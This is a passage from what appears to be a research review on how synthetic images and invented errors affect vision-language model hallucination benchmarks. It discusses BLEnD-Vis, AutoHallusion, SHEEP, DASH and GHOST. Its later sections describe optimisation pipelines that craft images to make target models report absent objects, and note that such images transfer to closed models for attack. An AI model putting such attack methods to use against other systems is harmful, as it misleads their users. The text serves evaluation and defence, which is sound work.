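The clearest experiment with images comes from Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, a benchmark about everyday culture. It shows a picture of something like a dish or a sport and asks which of four regions it comes from. All 4,916 of its images come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For 100 of the facts, the researchers also made images with the previous version of the generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash Image, and had annotators pick real photographs from the web. Three models then answered the questions with each set:

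| Model | Photographs (% correct) | Newer generator (% correct) | Older generator (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83 | 81 | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78 | 76 | 55 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68 | 67 | 47 |

The older generator lowered accuracy by 21.3 points on average, and the newer one by 1.7. The older generator's effect was nearly the same for all three models (20, 23 and 21 points), so it was mostly a difference in β. The models also ranked in the same order on all three sets, which is unsurprising given how much they differ in size. The older generator would therefore have been good enough for ranking these models, but it would have greatly overstated their error rates.

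Tan and colleagues conclude that the newer images are a valid stand-in for photographs. That is probably about right for average accuracy on this task, but 100 facts are too few to establish it precisely. If a model's result changed on 20 of the 100 facts, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so a true gap of several points is quite possible. The results from the three models also aren't independent, because all three saw the same pictures.

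Similar averages can also hide errors that cancel out. The prompts named the region, so the generator may have added stereotypical details that give the answer away. But Tan and colleagues warn that generated images may "flatten" cultural nuances by showing a generic version of a regional object, which would make the question harder. Their human check wouldn't necessarily catch either problem. Annotators rejected only 27 of 500 sampled images, but their instructions allowed generic pictures that suited the context.

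The benchmark tests cultural knowledge, so models usually err by naming the wrong region rather than inventing an object. It still shows how much synthetic images can vary between two versions of the same product.

A smaller experiment used a test closer to hallucination, in which the picture contradicts what a model would predict. The benchmark in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) originally used cartoonish images from DALL-E 3 and Flux. The researchers remade 45 items with GPT-4o's image generator to look more realistic, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell by 0 to 2.2 points. Since 2.2 points is one item in 45, the result rules out a large drop like the one in BLEnD-Vis but not a small effect. Another limitation is that GPT-4o was answering questions about pictures from its own generator.

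Most benchmarks of this type use only one or two generators. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that the odd images in PhD were made with DALL-E and those in another set with DALL-E and Flux. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o for its own subtle changes, such as giving a dog a fifth leg. It describes both as state-of-the-art generators, yet models scored 21 points lower in BLEnD-Vis when Gemini 2.0 Flash made the images. That loss may not carry over, because adding a leg to a dog is a different task from drawing a regional dish from scratch.

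### The same events in different rendering styles

A simulator allows a cleaner comparison because it can redraw exactly the same events in another style. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with scenes of a robot doing household tasks. A model gets either ordered actions with shuffled images or ordered images with shuffled actions, and has to put the shuffled part in order.

GPT-5 mini answered 300 questions about scenes in the simulator's default style and in three others: a more accurate simulation of light, a plainer one without reflections or stage lights, and a photorealistic version from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Its results in these three styles did not differ significantly from its results in the default (all p-values were at least 0.2). A second model, InternVL3.5-241B, was similarly insensitive to style.

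The test could detect the effects of some changes to the images. A much wider field of view lowered GPT-5 mini's scores significantly, and raising the camera by half a metre lowered its score by 13 points when it had to order images. But when it had to order actions, raising the camera lowered its score by 6 points, which was not a significant drop. The test could therefore have missed an effect of rendering style of about that size.

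Wang, Huang and colleagues also filmed a real kitchen, dinner table and workspace, and wrote 960 questions about the videos. They found no significant gap between simulation and reality for InternVL3.5-241B. When ordering images, the model put 48% of neighbouring steps in the correct order on real videos and 45% in the simulator, averaged over the eight sequence lengths. When ordering actions, it averaged 57% on real videos and 52% in the simulator. The gap was larger for some short sequences. For actions at length four, the model scored 88% on real videos and 70% in the simulator. The videos show different scenes and events from the simulator, so that gap may have nothing to do with realism.

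ENACT is weak evidence about hallucination tests. It attributes the models' failures mainly to reasoning over many steps, and if that is right, more realistic images shouldn't help much. Realism could matter more when a model is asked whether a small, partly hidden mug is on a desk. ENACT does classify 44% of GPT-5's errors in ordering images as "hallucinations", but these are changes implied by a wrong order, not things the model claimed to see.

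### Scenes that a model proposes for its own test

The three models in the BLEnD-Vis image comparison and the two in ENACT's realism tests had no part in choosing the content. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, used the target model's own expectations to build misleading scenes. Their items are adversarial in the sense that the pipeline builds them to make a particular model fail. It starts with a generated scene or a photograph, asks the model which objects it associates with the scene, and then does one of three things:

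1. It pastes in an object that the model considers out of place, such as a cooking pot in an office, and asks about it.
2. It pastes in one object of a familiar pair, such as a coffee maker, and asks about the other, such as coffee beans.
3. It erases an object that the model strongly associates with the rest of the scene, and asks about the missing object.

The questions concern whether an object is present and where it is relative to others. The pipeline repeats them with different amounts of context, sometimes including the model's own caption. An attack succeeds if an answer contradicts the answer key or another of the model's answers.

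Across five models and the three strategies, an average of 97.7% of attacks on synthetic scenes succeeded, compared with 98.7% on "real-world" scenes. The real-world scenes are COCO photographs with objects pasted in or erased, so the 98.7% isn't a failure rate on ordinary photographs.

Both figures are hard to interpret because each case includes several questions, and one wrong answer is apparently enough for the attack to count as successful. A model that errs independently on 30% of questions would get at least one of ten questions wrong 97% of the time. When Wu and colleagues pasted in objects that suited the scene, 93.0% of attacks on GPT-4V still succeeded, compared with 96.0% for objects that were out of place. GPT-4V answered 66.0% of the questions correctly on a fixed benchmark that they later selected from these experiments.

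The share of cases with a wrong answer about an object's existence is more informative. For GPT-4V, it was 62.0% with out-of-place objects and 27.5% with suitable ones, so expectations clearly mattered. But a model that says a pasted pot is absent has missed an object, which is the opposite of hallucinating one. The share also fell as objects got larger, from 78.5% at 100 pixels wide to 43.5% at 400 pixels wide, in scenes 1,024 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues attribute this effect to the vision encoder.

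### Exchanging the model that proposes the scenes

In the main experiment, each model faced scenes built from its own expectations. Wu and colleagues then gave the other four models the scenes built with GPT-4V. The table shows the percentage of cases with a wrong answer about existence, first on a model's own scenes and then on GPT-4V's:

| Model | Out-of-place object added | One of a pair added | Expected object erased |
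|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 75.5 → 66.5 | 99.5 → 67.0 | 77.0 → 74.5 |
| Claude 3 | 81.5 → 82.0 | 86.0 → 89.0 | 92.0 → 94.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4 → 70.5 | 98.4 → 64.1 | 71.4 → 69.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.8 → 61.8 | 99.3 → 78.2 | 72.7 → 68.1 |

When the pipeline added an object, every model except Claude 3 hallucinated less on GPT-4V's scenes than on its own, often by a wide margin. When the pipeline erased an object, it mattered little which model's scenes were used, though all four models did slightly worse on GPT-4V's if questions about position are included. One possible reason for the difference between adding and erasing is that a model has far more freedom when it proposes a new object than when it can only pick one already in the scene.

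Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by differences in what models expect: an object that seems out of place to GPT-4V may seem less odd to Gemini. However, GPT-4V's scenes may simply be easier for everyone, which would be a difference in β and not in γ. To separate the two, both models have to answer both sets. If y_AB is model A's error rate on scenes from model B, the average disadvantage on one's own scenes is

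$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{AA} - y_{AB}) + (y_{BB} - y_{BA})\right]$$

The disadvantage models have on their own scenes is each model's error rate on its own scenes minus its error rate on the other model's, averaged across the two models. Averaging cancels out differences in the scenes' general difficulty and the models' general ability. For out-of-place objects, Gemini's error rate was 9 points higher on its own scenes than on GPT-4V's, and GPT-4V's error rate on its own scenes was 62%. If GPT-4V failed on 71% of Gemini's scenes, the disadvantage would be zero and Gemini's scenes would just be harder. If it failed on 53%, the disadvantage would be 9 points.

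For this strategy, Wu and colleagues varied which of GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA-1.5 proposed the objects and which answered the questions. They report that hallucinations were usually more common when the same model did both, which supports their explanation, although the effect varied with the measure they used.

GPT-4V had a third role, grading whether answers matched the key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes a bias in the test items, which favour the model that generated them, from a bias in the grading, where a model scores its own answers too generously. A model that both generates the items and grades the answers can introduce both biases. GPT-4V ranked as the most robust model in AutoHallusion, and an independent grader would make that result easier to trust.

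### When a model writes its own answer key

Text benchmarks show a bias in the opposite direction. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to every model. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the seven models' average on the same test, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. On tests they had written themselves, models' ratios were higher by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 10% and 6% of the average model's score.

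Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. When a model supplied only the answers to human-written questions, it gained 0.092 in mathematics, compared with 0.021 when it only rephrased the questions. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking the test, and the repeated mistake counts as correct.

This fits with the AutoHallusion result, where the model chooses the misleading content but the answer key comes from what the pipeline added or erased, so the model's own expectations lower its score. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's errors go into the key and raise its score. An image benchmark could have either bias, or both. If a vision-language model's description of a picture becomes the key, any object the model hallucinates counts as correct, and the test misses the error it is meant to find.

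Synthetic tests improve when several models help make them. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase each other's questions and correct the answer keys using each other's answers, then gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

New question wording can change scores even if the pictures stay the same. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered 69.3% of the original questions correctly, but 42.0% of the questions generated directly from the image. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The paper acknowledges that the new questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to vision. The researchers therefore withheld the images, and the open models' accuracy fell sharply. This shows that the questions require the picture, but not that a wrong answer is a hallucination.

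### Invented answers as tests of hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector is a program that flags anything in a model's answer that the image doesn't support. To test one, researchers need answers with known errors. They can invent these answers or collect them from models, but collecting them is slow because most model answers contain no error.

According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors in machine translation differ fundamentally from real hallucinations. Some real hallucinations are completely detached from the source text, and swapping a word in a good translation doesn't reproduce that. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues more generally that, in text, a detector encounters different errors depending on whether they occur naturally, are provoked or are constructed, so its scores on different benchmarks aren't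 directly comparable.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) tested this for images. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 human-written ones, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The questions come with real photographs, some of them from HaloQuest. Writers imitated a model's style and put one type of mistake in each answer: an invented object, a wrong description, misread text or a wrong count. Only 400 of the human-written answers are originals. The other 1,200 are machine translations of those 400, corrected by people.

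Three annotators marked the errors in each answer without relying on the writer's label. The table compares the sources on four measures:

| Who wrote the answers | Annotator agreement on whether there is an error | How well a classifier recognizes the source (F1, English) | Accuracy of a Gemma 3 judge (%) | Correlation of detector scores with those on human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
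| People | 0.57 | 0.88 | 66.4 | |
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 54.3 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 53.2 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.72 | 57.4 | 0.92 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 48.5 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | 0.88 | 45.9 | 0.71 |

Annotators agreed most about the human-written answers. Their chance-corrected agreement on these was 0.57, which means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. For a random sample of model answers it was 0.41, or about 70%. Mickus and colleagues describe the increase as within the range of variation between models and languages. That description is generous, since 0.57 is higher than the figure for any model or language, although it exceeds the highest of them by less than the spread among them.

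High agreement makes the answer key reliable, but it is partly a result of the writers' instructions, which required each mistake to be discoverable from the image alone and the rest of the answer to be correct. Models' own errors are not restricted in this way. They include borderline cases, such as a guess about where a photograph was taken, and a detector has to handle those too.

The classifier used only words and short strings of characters. It recognized human-written and Qwen3-VL answers equally easily, and Gemma 3 answers nearly as easily. Traces of machine translation may have helped it recognize the human-written answers, since three quarters of them in each language are translations. A detector trained on both human-written and model-written answers could learn to flag the human style, because the human-written answers nearly always contain an error by design.

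### How well human-written errors predict detector performance

The Gemma 3 judge, which had to name the type of error in an answer or report none, correctly classified 66.4% of the human-written answers and an average of 51.9% of the models' answers. Its accuracy on human-written answers therefore overstates its accuracy on the models' answers by about 15 points. The mix of error types may explain some of this gap, because the writers aimed for equal numbers of each type, while misread text and wrong counts are less common in the models' answers than in the human-written ones.

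A second detector, adapted from HalluShift++, looks for signs of hallucination inside a model as it processes an answer. When it only had to separate hallucinated words from the rest, it found 85% of them in human-written answers and 67% in the random sample of model answers. A possible reason is that a model would often assign a low probability to a mistake invented by a person, whereas its own mistakes were probable enough for it to generate. If so, detectors that use a model's confidence would do better on invented errors than on real ones.

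For comparing detectors, their ranking matters more than their absolute scores. Mickus and colleagues used ten models as judges in each of the four languages, and correlated the 40 scores on human-written answers with the 40 scores on each model's answers. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 and averaged 0.81. Scores on two different models' answers mostly correlated at 0.66 to 0.83. Human-written answers were therefore about as good as another model's answers, and usually better, for predicting scores on a given model's answers. Qwen3-VL was an exception, because answers from Gemma 3 and MiniCPM-V predicted scores on its answers better than human-written answers did.

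These correlations are less precise than they would be with 40 independent scores, because the same ten judges appear four times. With 40 independent scores, a correlation of 0.81 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.90. With only ten, the interval would be 0.37 to 0.95. The actual width is somewhere between the two. The judges also range from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability raises a correlation, as it did in HaloQuest.

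SHEEP also shows how a detector can depend on one model. The HalluShift++ detector used LLaVA-NeXT's internal signals. Its F1 score improved on every source when Mickus and colleagues set its threshold using human-written answers or answers from any of the other four models, but fell slightly on every source when they used LLaVA-NeXT's own answers.

They conclude that human-written errors are a viable substitute for model errors in testing detectors. They acknowledge considerable limits: they tried few detectors, some of which performed close to chance on parts of the data, and broader evidence is needed that scores on human-written errors predict scores on true hallucinations. Their data gives quite good support for a narrower use, roughly ranking detectors without tying the test to one model that will soon be outdated.

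### How many makers a test needs

Adding more items from the same maker doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of maker. Suppose β varies between generators with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model is right about 75% of the time. A test with 10,000 images from one generator has a standard error of about 10 points as an estimate of the model's average score across generators, nearly all of it due to the choice of generator. With four generators and 250 images from each, the standard error is about 5 points. This assumes the four are a random sample, which is optimistic if they are versions of the same product or were trained on the same images.

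Changing the maker of the test items won't reveal a flaw that the makers share. The detectors in *HalluPeer* (2026), a text benchmark about errors in scientific peer reviews, were trained on errors that one language model had inserted into reviews. When two other models inserted the errors, the F1 score for the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The researchers then searched 1,161 real reviews and found 20 genuine errors. A detector caught all 20, but with a false positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, it flagged about 250 sound reviews, or more than 12 for every real error. Changing the maker did not reveal this problem because all three models followed the same list of error types and the same procedure.

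The type of error can matter more than its origin. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on artificial errors in restored images, such as sharpened versions of degraded ones. The detector's AUROC was 0.91 for artificial errors that contradicted the input, 0.77 for artificial errors consistent with it, and 0.73 for the output of real restoration models. Both artificial types came from the same source, but the score on the harder type was much closer to the score on real output. A test with only the easier type, whichever generator produced it, would have made the detector look far better on real errors than it is.

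## Searching for images that cause hallucinations and checking them on real photographs

People who design misleading images can only test for mistakes they think of. An automatic search can find others by optimising images to make a target model hallucinate. The target model is bound to fail on the resulting images, so researchers learn more by testing whether the same failure occurs on real images and in other models.

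Two systems search for images that cause hallucinations. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses optimised images only as queries for finding real ones, while *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) keeps the generated images as the test items.

### How DASH finds real counterparts

DASH asks a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and looks for images without a leopard for which the target model answers "yes". It does this for 380 kinds of object, from everyday ones in COCO to rare animals and foods, in five steps:

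1. A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. For a hummingbird, this could be a garden full of red flowers.
2. A fast version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws each scene. An optimiser then adjusts the generator's inputs for 25 steps, so that the target model says "yes" while an object detector, OWLv2, finds nothing.
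3. Each optimised image becomes a query to ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. DASH retrieves the 20 images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. It keeps an image only if the detector's confidence in the object is no higher than 0.1 and the target model says "yes".
4. For each image that passes, DASH retrieves 50 neighbours, removes near-duplicates and applies the same two filters. This checks whether the failure extends to similar images or was a one-off.
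5. DASH groups the remaining images into clusters by visual similarity.

The optimiser in step 2 minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{vlm}}(C) = -\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{yes} \mid q(C)) \qquad L_{\text{det}}(C) = -\log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\bigr)$$

C stands for the generator's inputs (the encoded description and the random noise), and q(C) is the image they produce. The first loss falls as the model becomes more confident in "yes". In one example, the probability that PaliGemma reported a gar, a kind of fish, rose from 3% to 68%, which lowers this loss from 3.5 to 0.4. The second loss penalizes images in which the detector finds the object, because the easiest way to get a "yes" is to draw it. If the detector were 90% confident that the image contained a gar, this loss would be 2.3.

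Optimising the generator's inputs keeps the image recognisable, so the retrieval step can look for similar real photographs. Changing the pixels directly would usually produce adversarial noise with no meaning to a person.

### What DASH found

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on three models. They also ran a simpler version that skips the optimisation and searches with the written descriptions.

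| Target model | Images found with descriptions | Images found with optimised images | Clusters (descriptions) | Clusters (optimised images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The total is over 19,000 clusters and about 950,000 images, although an image found for two models or by both versions counts more than once. People who checked a sample of the images found for PaliGemma saw the object in about 5% of them.

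The failures found with descriptions tend to make sense. For example, PaliGemma reported a fireboat when shown a water cannon. The optimised images led to stranger failures. A search for "leopard" that began with cracks in a rock ended with a picture of beads, and PaliGemma also reported leopards in real pictures of beads. It reported a bathtub in pictures of bath bombs, and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees.

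Some of these failures depend on the wording of the question as well as the image. Across eleven wordings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on the images found for them. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% when the question was "Is [object] in the image?", the wording used in its training data.

### What retrieval can and can't establish

DASH is the most direct test so far of whether a failure on synthetic images also occurs on natural ones. Gao and colleagues made copies of photographs, and a copy might no longer match the answer key. DASH starts from a failure and looks for it in images that nobody made for the test. If PaliGemma reports a leopard in one generated picture of beads, the generator may have left a leopard-like smudge. If it also reports leopards in a whole cluster of ordinary pictures of beads, a smudge can't explain those errors.

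Augustin and colleagues don't report what share of the optimised images had a real counterpart, which is the number that would matter most for the validity of synthetic tests. PaliGemma's optimised images led to about 10 clusters per object, but the share can't be calculated from this because several of the 50 queries can lead to one cluster and one query can lead to several.

Some counterparts may also be coincidences. For "ptarmigan", a bird of cold regions, PaliGemma answered "yes" to mountainsides, auroras and surreal artwork. Augustin and colleagues suggest that it learned a false meaning of the word from place names such as Ptarmigan Peak. A model that has learned a word this loosely may answer "yes" to many kinds of images. If it did so for 5% of all images, 20 randomly chosen images would include at least one "counterpart" 64% of the time. This is a concern for rare objects, for which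 DASH found the most images, but less so for everyday objects, about which models rarely answer "yes" at random.

Searching with descriptions is a partial control for the effect of optimisation. Searching with optimised images found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many failures, so optimisation seems to help, but some of the difference may come from searching with an image instead of text. A cleaner control would search with the generated images before optimisation.

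A failed retrieval is even harder to interpret. The synthetic failure may be an artefact, or the right photographs may exist but not be in ReLAION-5B. CLIP may also match the overall scene and ignore the small detail that misled the model. The strict detector threshold discards some good examples because the detector can also mistake bath bombs for a bathtub. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that DASH can't find every systematic hallucination, and that some kinds of image are too rare to find even among billions of images.

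These images are also "real" only in the sense that they come from the web and nobody made them to mislead a model. Some clusters contain cartoon frogs, drawings or harbours built in Minecraft, so not all of the images are photographs.

### Do the same images mislead other models?

The transfer rate is the share of images found to fool one model that also fool another. Augustin and colleagues measured it for nine models, excluding the images originally found to fool the model being tested. They also measured how often each model recognised objects that were present, because a model can get a low transfer rate just by answering "no" often.

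| Model | Average transfer rate (%) | Correct about present objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 56 | 87 |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43 | 77 |
| PaliGemma | 35 | 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 31 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 31 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19 | 85 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 18 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 11 | 80 |

The models share some of these failures. Even Llama 3.2 Vision's 11% rate of false "yes" answers is probably above its normal rate, since other models falsely answer "yes" for about 4% of the absent objects in POPE. But most of the images that mislead the older models don't mislead the three strongest ones. Qwen2-VL's size made almost no difference.

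In 22 of 24 comparisons, images found through optimisation transferred slightly less well than those found with descriptions. This makes sense because the optimiser searches for one model's weaknesses, while the descriptions rely on associations that many models share.

From these results, Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B. They took images found for all three target models and kept those that also caused hallucinations in Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Two people then confirmed that the objects were absent, which left 1,341 images for 70 objects. The researchers added a similar number of images that do contain the objects.

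Three models that were not used to build DASH-B (PaliGemma 2, Ovis2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision) had a mean true negative rate of 48.6% on it, compared with 96.0% on POPE. GPT-4o-mini scored about 77% on DASH-B. A model can therefore score near the maximum on POPE and still report absent objects in many real images. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but better results from newer models would not change this conclusion about POPE.

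### How GHOST edits a photograph

GHOST slightly changes a photograph that doesn't contain the object. In one photograph of a banana on a plate, it reshapes the stem to look a bit like the edge of a blade, and several models then report a knife.

DASH runs the generator, the target model and the detector at every step, which takes 50 to 60 seconds per image. GHOST takes about 10 seconds because it optimises only the photograph's CLIP embedding, c. A small trained network, Π, translates c into the kind of input that the target's language model normally gets from its own vision encoder. The objective has three parts:

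$$L(c) = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid \Pi(c)) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{clip}} \cos(c, t) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{reg}} \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

The first part pushes the model towards "yes". The second uses t, the CLIP embedding of phrases that describe the object, to push the image away from depicting it. The third keeps c close to c₀, the embedding of the original photograph. For Qwen2.5-VL, the weights λ were 15 and 10.

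If the probability of "yes" reaches 0.8 within 100 steps, a version of Stable Diffusion called unCLIP turns the embedding into an image. It starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph rather than pure noise, which preserves the layout. GHOST allows up to four attempts per photograph. An attempt succeeds if the target model outputs "yes" for the finished image and OWLv2 doesn't detect the object.

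Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose ten COCO objects, including knives, boats and vases. For each object, they used CLIP to select the 1,000 photographs closest to its name among those that didn't contain it. They then dropped every photograph for which the target model already said "yes".

| Target model | Dropped photographs | Starting photographs | Successes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
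| Qwen2.5-VL | 577 | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1,214 | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1,111 | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the detector removed 2,737 generated images, nearly as many as the 2,816 that counted as successes, so the search often draws the object despite the second part of the objective. GHOST accepts an image if the detector's confidence is below 0.5, a much more lenient threshold than DASH's. When the researchers required four different detectors to miss the object, the success rate for five objects was 22.7%, compared with 31.8% for the same five in the main experiment. People who looked at the Qwen2.5-VL images reported the object in about 14% of their answers.

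GHOST also reached a 32.2% average success rate on five questions about attributes and relations, such as whether a vase is transparent or a boat is near the shore. That result means little because no detector or person checked the answers. If the search moves the shore closer to the boat, "yes" is correct but still counts as a success for GHOST.

### How natural the images look

Yazdan Parast and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. They compared GHOST's images with COCO photographs to measure realism, and with the starting photographs to measure how much the content had changed. As a baseline, they had unCLIP regenerate the same starting photographs without optimisation.

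| Target model | Distance from COCO photographs: plain regeneration | Distance from COCO photographs: GHOST | Distance from starting photographs: plain regeneration | Distance from starting photographs: GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.5 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.5 | 26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 44.8 | 51.7 | 32.1 | 34.9 |

For two of the three models, GHOST's images are about as realistic as the generator's normal output and closer to the original photographs. They are presumably closer partly because GHOST starts from a noised copy of the photograph. Volunteers rated the naturalness of GHOST's images 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the generator's normal output.

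These scores show that the optimisation adds little visible damage, but an average of about 3.5 for both kinds of image suggests that many of them don't pass for photographs. FID also compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a banana's stem looks wrong, and the model's answer may depend only on the stem.

### GHOST's transfer rates and the missing baseline

GHOST's images transferred to other models much more often than DASH's did. The table shows the percentage of successful images that also made another model say "yes":

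| Model tested | Images made for Qwen2.5-VL | Images made for LLaVA-1.6 | Images made for GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 71.1 | 54.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 50.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 65.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 72.0 | 50.5 | |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.2 | | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | | 52.6 | 63.2 |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that different models share common failure patterns. To support this, they also needed to report how often GPT-4o answers "yes" to the unedited photographs and to plain regenerations of them, but they give neither rate. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 66.5% is due to the optimised cues and how much to the choice of photographs or the generator.

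The missing baselines are probably low, judging by other numbers in the study. The three target models answered "yes" to between 6% and 12% of the unedited photographs. Plain regeneration probably doesn't raise this rate much for Qwen2.5-VL. GHOST generated 31,081 images for that model, and even if Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to every image that the detector removed, it answered "no" to 82% of the total. Images without optimised cues would presumably mislead it even less often.

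Wrong answer keys can't explain the transfer either. Even if the object really is visible in 14% of the images and GPT-4o said "yes" to all of those, it would still have hallucinated on about 61% of the rest. The transfer therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

Comparing GHOST with DASH is more informative about photographs. Both studies searched for images that make LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral (which the GHOST study calls LLaVA-1.6) hallucinate, then tested those images on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The transfer rate was 15% for DASH's real images and 50% for GHOST's generated ones. The comparison is rough because the studies used different objects and GHOST's looser detector threshold let through more images that resemble or contain the object. Still, the gap is consistent with optimised images containing a much stronger misleading cue than the web images DASH retrieves. If so,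 GHOST's transfer rates are weak evidence of how often models fail on the same photographs.

### Existence and prevalence

A search can prove that failures exist. How often they happen in use is a separate question. Let P(x) be the share of all requests that consist of a particular image and question x, and let h(x) be the probability that the model hallucinates on it. The error rate in use is then

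$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

A search finds cases where h(x) is high, but it provides no information about P(x).

GHOST's 29.9% is the share of starting photographs for which the search found a failure within its limits. More searching would raise it. For Qwen2.5-VL, about 9% of the generated images succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance, four attempts would succeed for 31% of photographs and ten attempts for 61%, with no change in the model. Looser settings also raise the success rate. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues started from randomly chosen photographs, they allowed larger changes to the image and accepted a lower probability of "yes". The success rate for four objects was 39%, compared with 32% for the same objects in the main experiment, even though the random photographs were less related to the objects.

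They also ran DASH on COCO's 118,000 photographs for comparison. For Qwen2.5-VL, the version with descriptions found 57 failures and the version with optimised images found 42, both reported as success rates of 0.1%. These rates don't measure how often Qwen2.5-VL hallucinates on photographs, because DASH doesn't show the model all 118,000. With its usual settings, DASH retrieves at most 10,000 images for ten objects in the first round, then searches for images similar to those that caused hallucinations. It also relies on finding many similar images, which is much easier among billions of images than in COCO, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues point out.

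GHOST's preparation shows how misleading the 0.1% is. Before any optimisation, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for 577 of 10,000 COCO photographs whose labels did not include the object. That is ten times as many as the better version of DASH found for the same ten objects in the same dataset. COCO's labels miss some objects, so some of the 577 answers must be correct, and DASH's strict detector would have removed others. Still, 5.8% is the closest either study comes to an ordinary error rate. It applies only to photographs that already resemble the object's name, and the rate for typical photographs would probably be lower.

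The number of failures found often depends more on the search than on the model. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a program to ask difficult questions about images and reports 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Those counts are a fair way to compare the two search methods, but a model with 126 known failures isn't necessarily worse than one with 109.

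### Why rare failures can still matter

Defenders of adversarial search can reply that prevalence is the wrong measure, because rare failures matter if a model is used enough or if a single mistake can do serious harm. Suppose one request in 100,000 triggers a certain hallucination. A random test of 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including such a case, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 of them daily. If each one could lead to a wrong diagnosis, it would be too risky to rely on random sampling to find the problem.

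This is a good argument for searching, but we still need to know P(x). A failure that occurs once in a trillion requests is harmless in practice, and a search may find it as easily as one that happens every day. How often a failure occurs depends on the question as much as the image, and few people who photograph beads will ask whether there is a leopard in the picture.

But Augustin and colleagues argue that false reports of objects are becoming more relevant as AI agents begin to process images by themselves. A program that tags photographs might ask about all 380 objects for each one. Even with a false "yes" rate of only 0.5% per question, it would add an average of nearly two wrong tags per photograph.

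Deliberate attacks are the other exception. An attacker doesn't need the image to occur naturally, so it is enough to show that such an image exists. GHOST's images transfer between models, so an attacker could build them with an open model and use them against a closed one such as GPT-4o. This makes GHOST's results more worrying for security than DASH's.

DASH is a better starting point for studying ordinary use, because its clusters could be used to estimate how common hallucinations are, though neither study does this. A researcher could collect a random sample of photographs of bath bombs, measure how often a model reports a bathtub in them, and then find out how often users send such photographs with a question about bathtubs.

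### Tests built from particular models' failures

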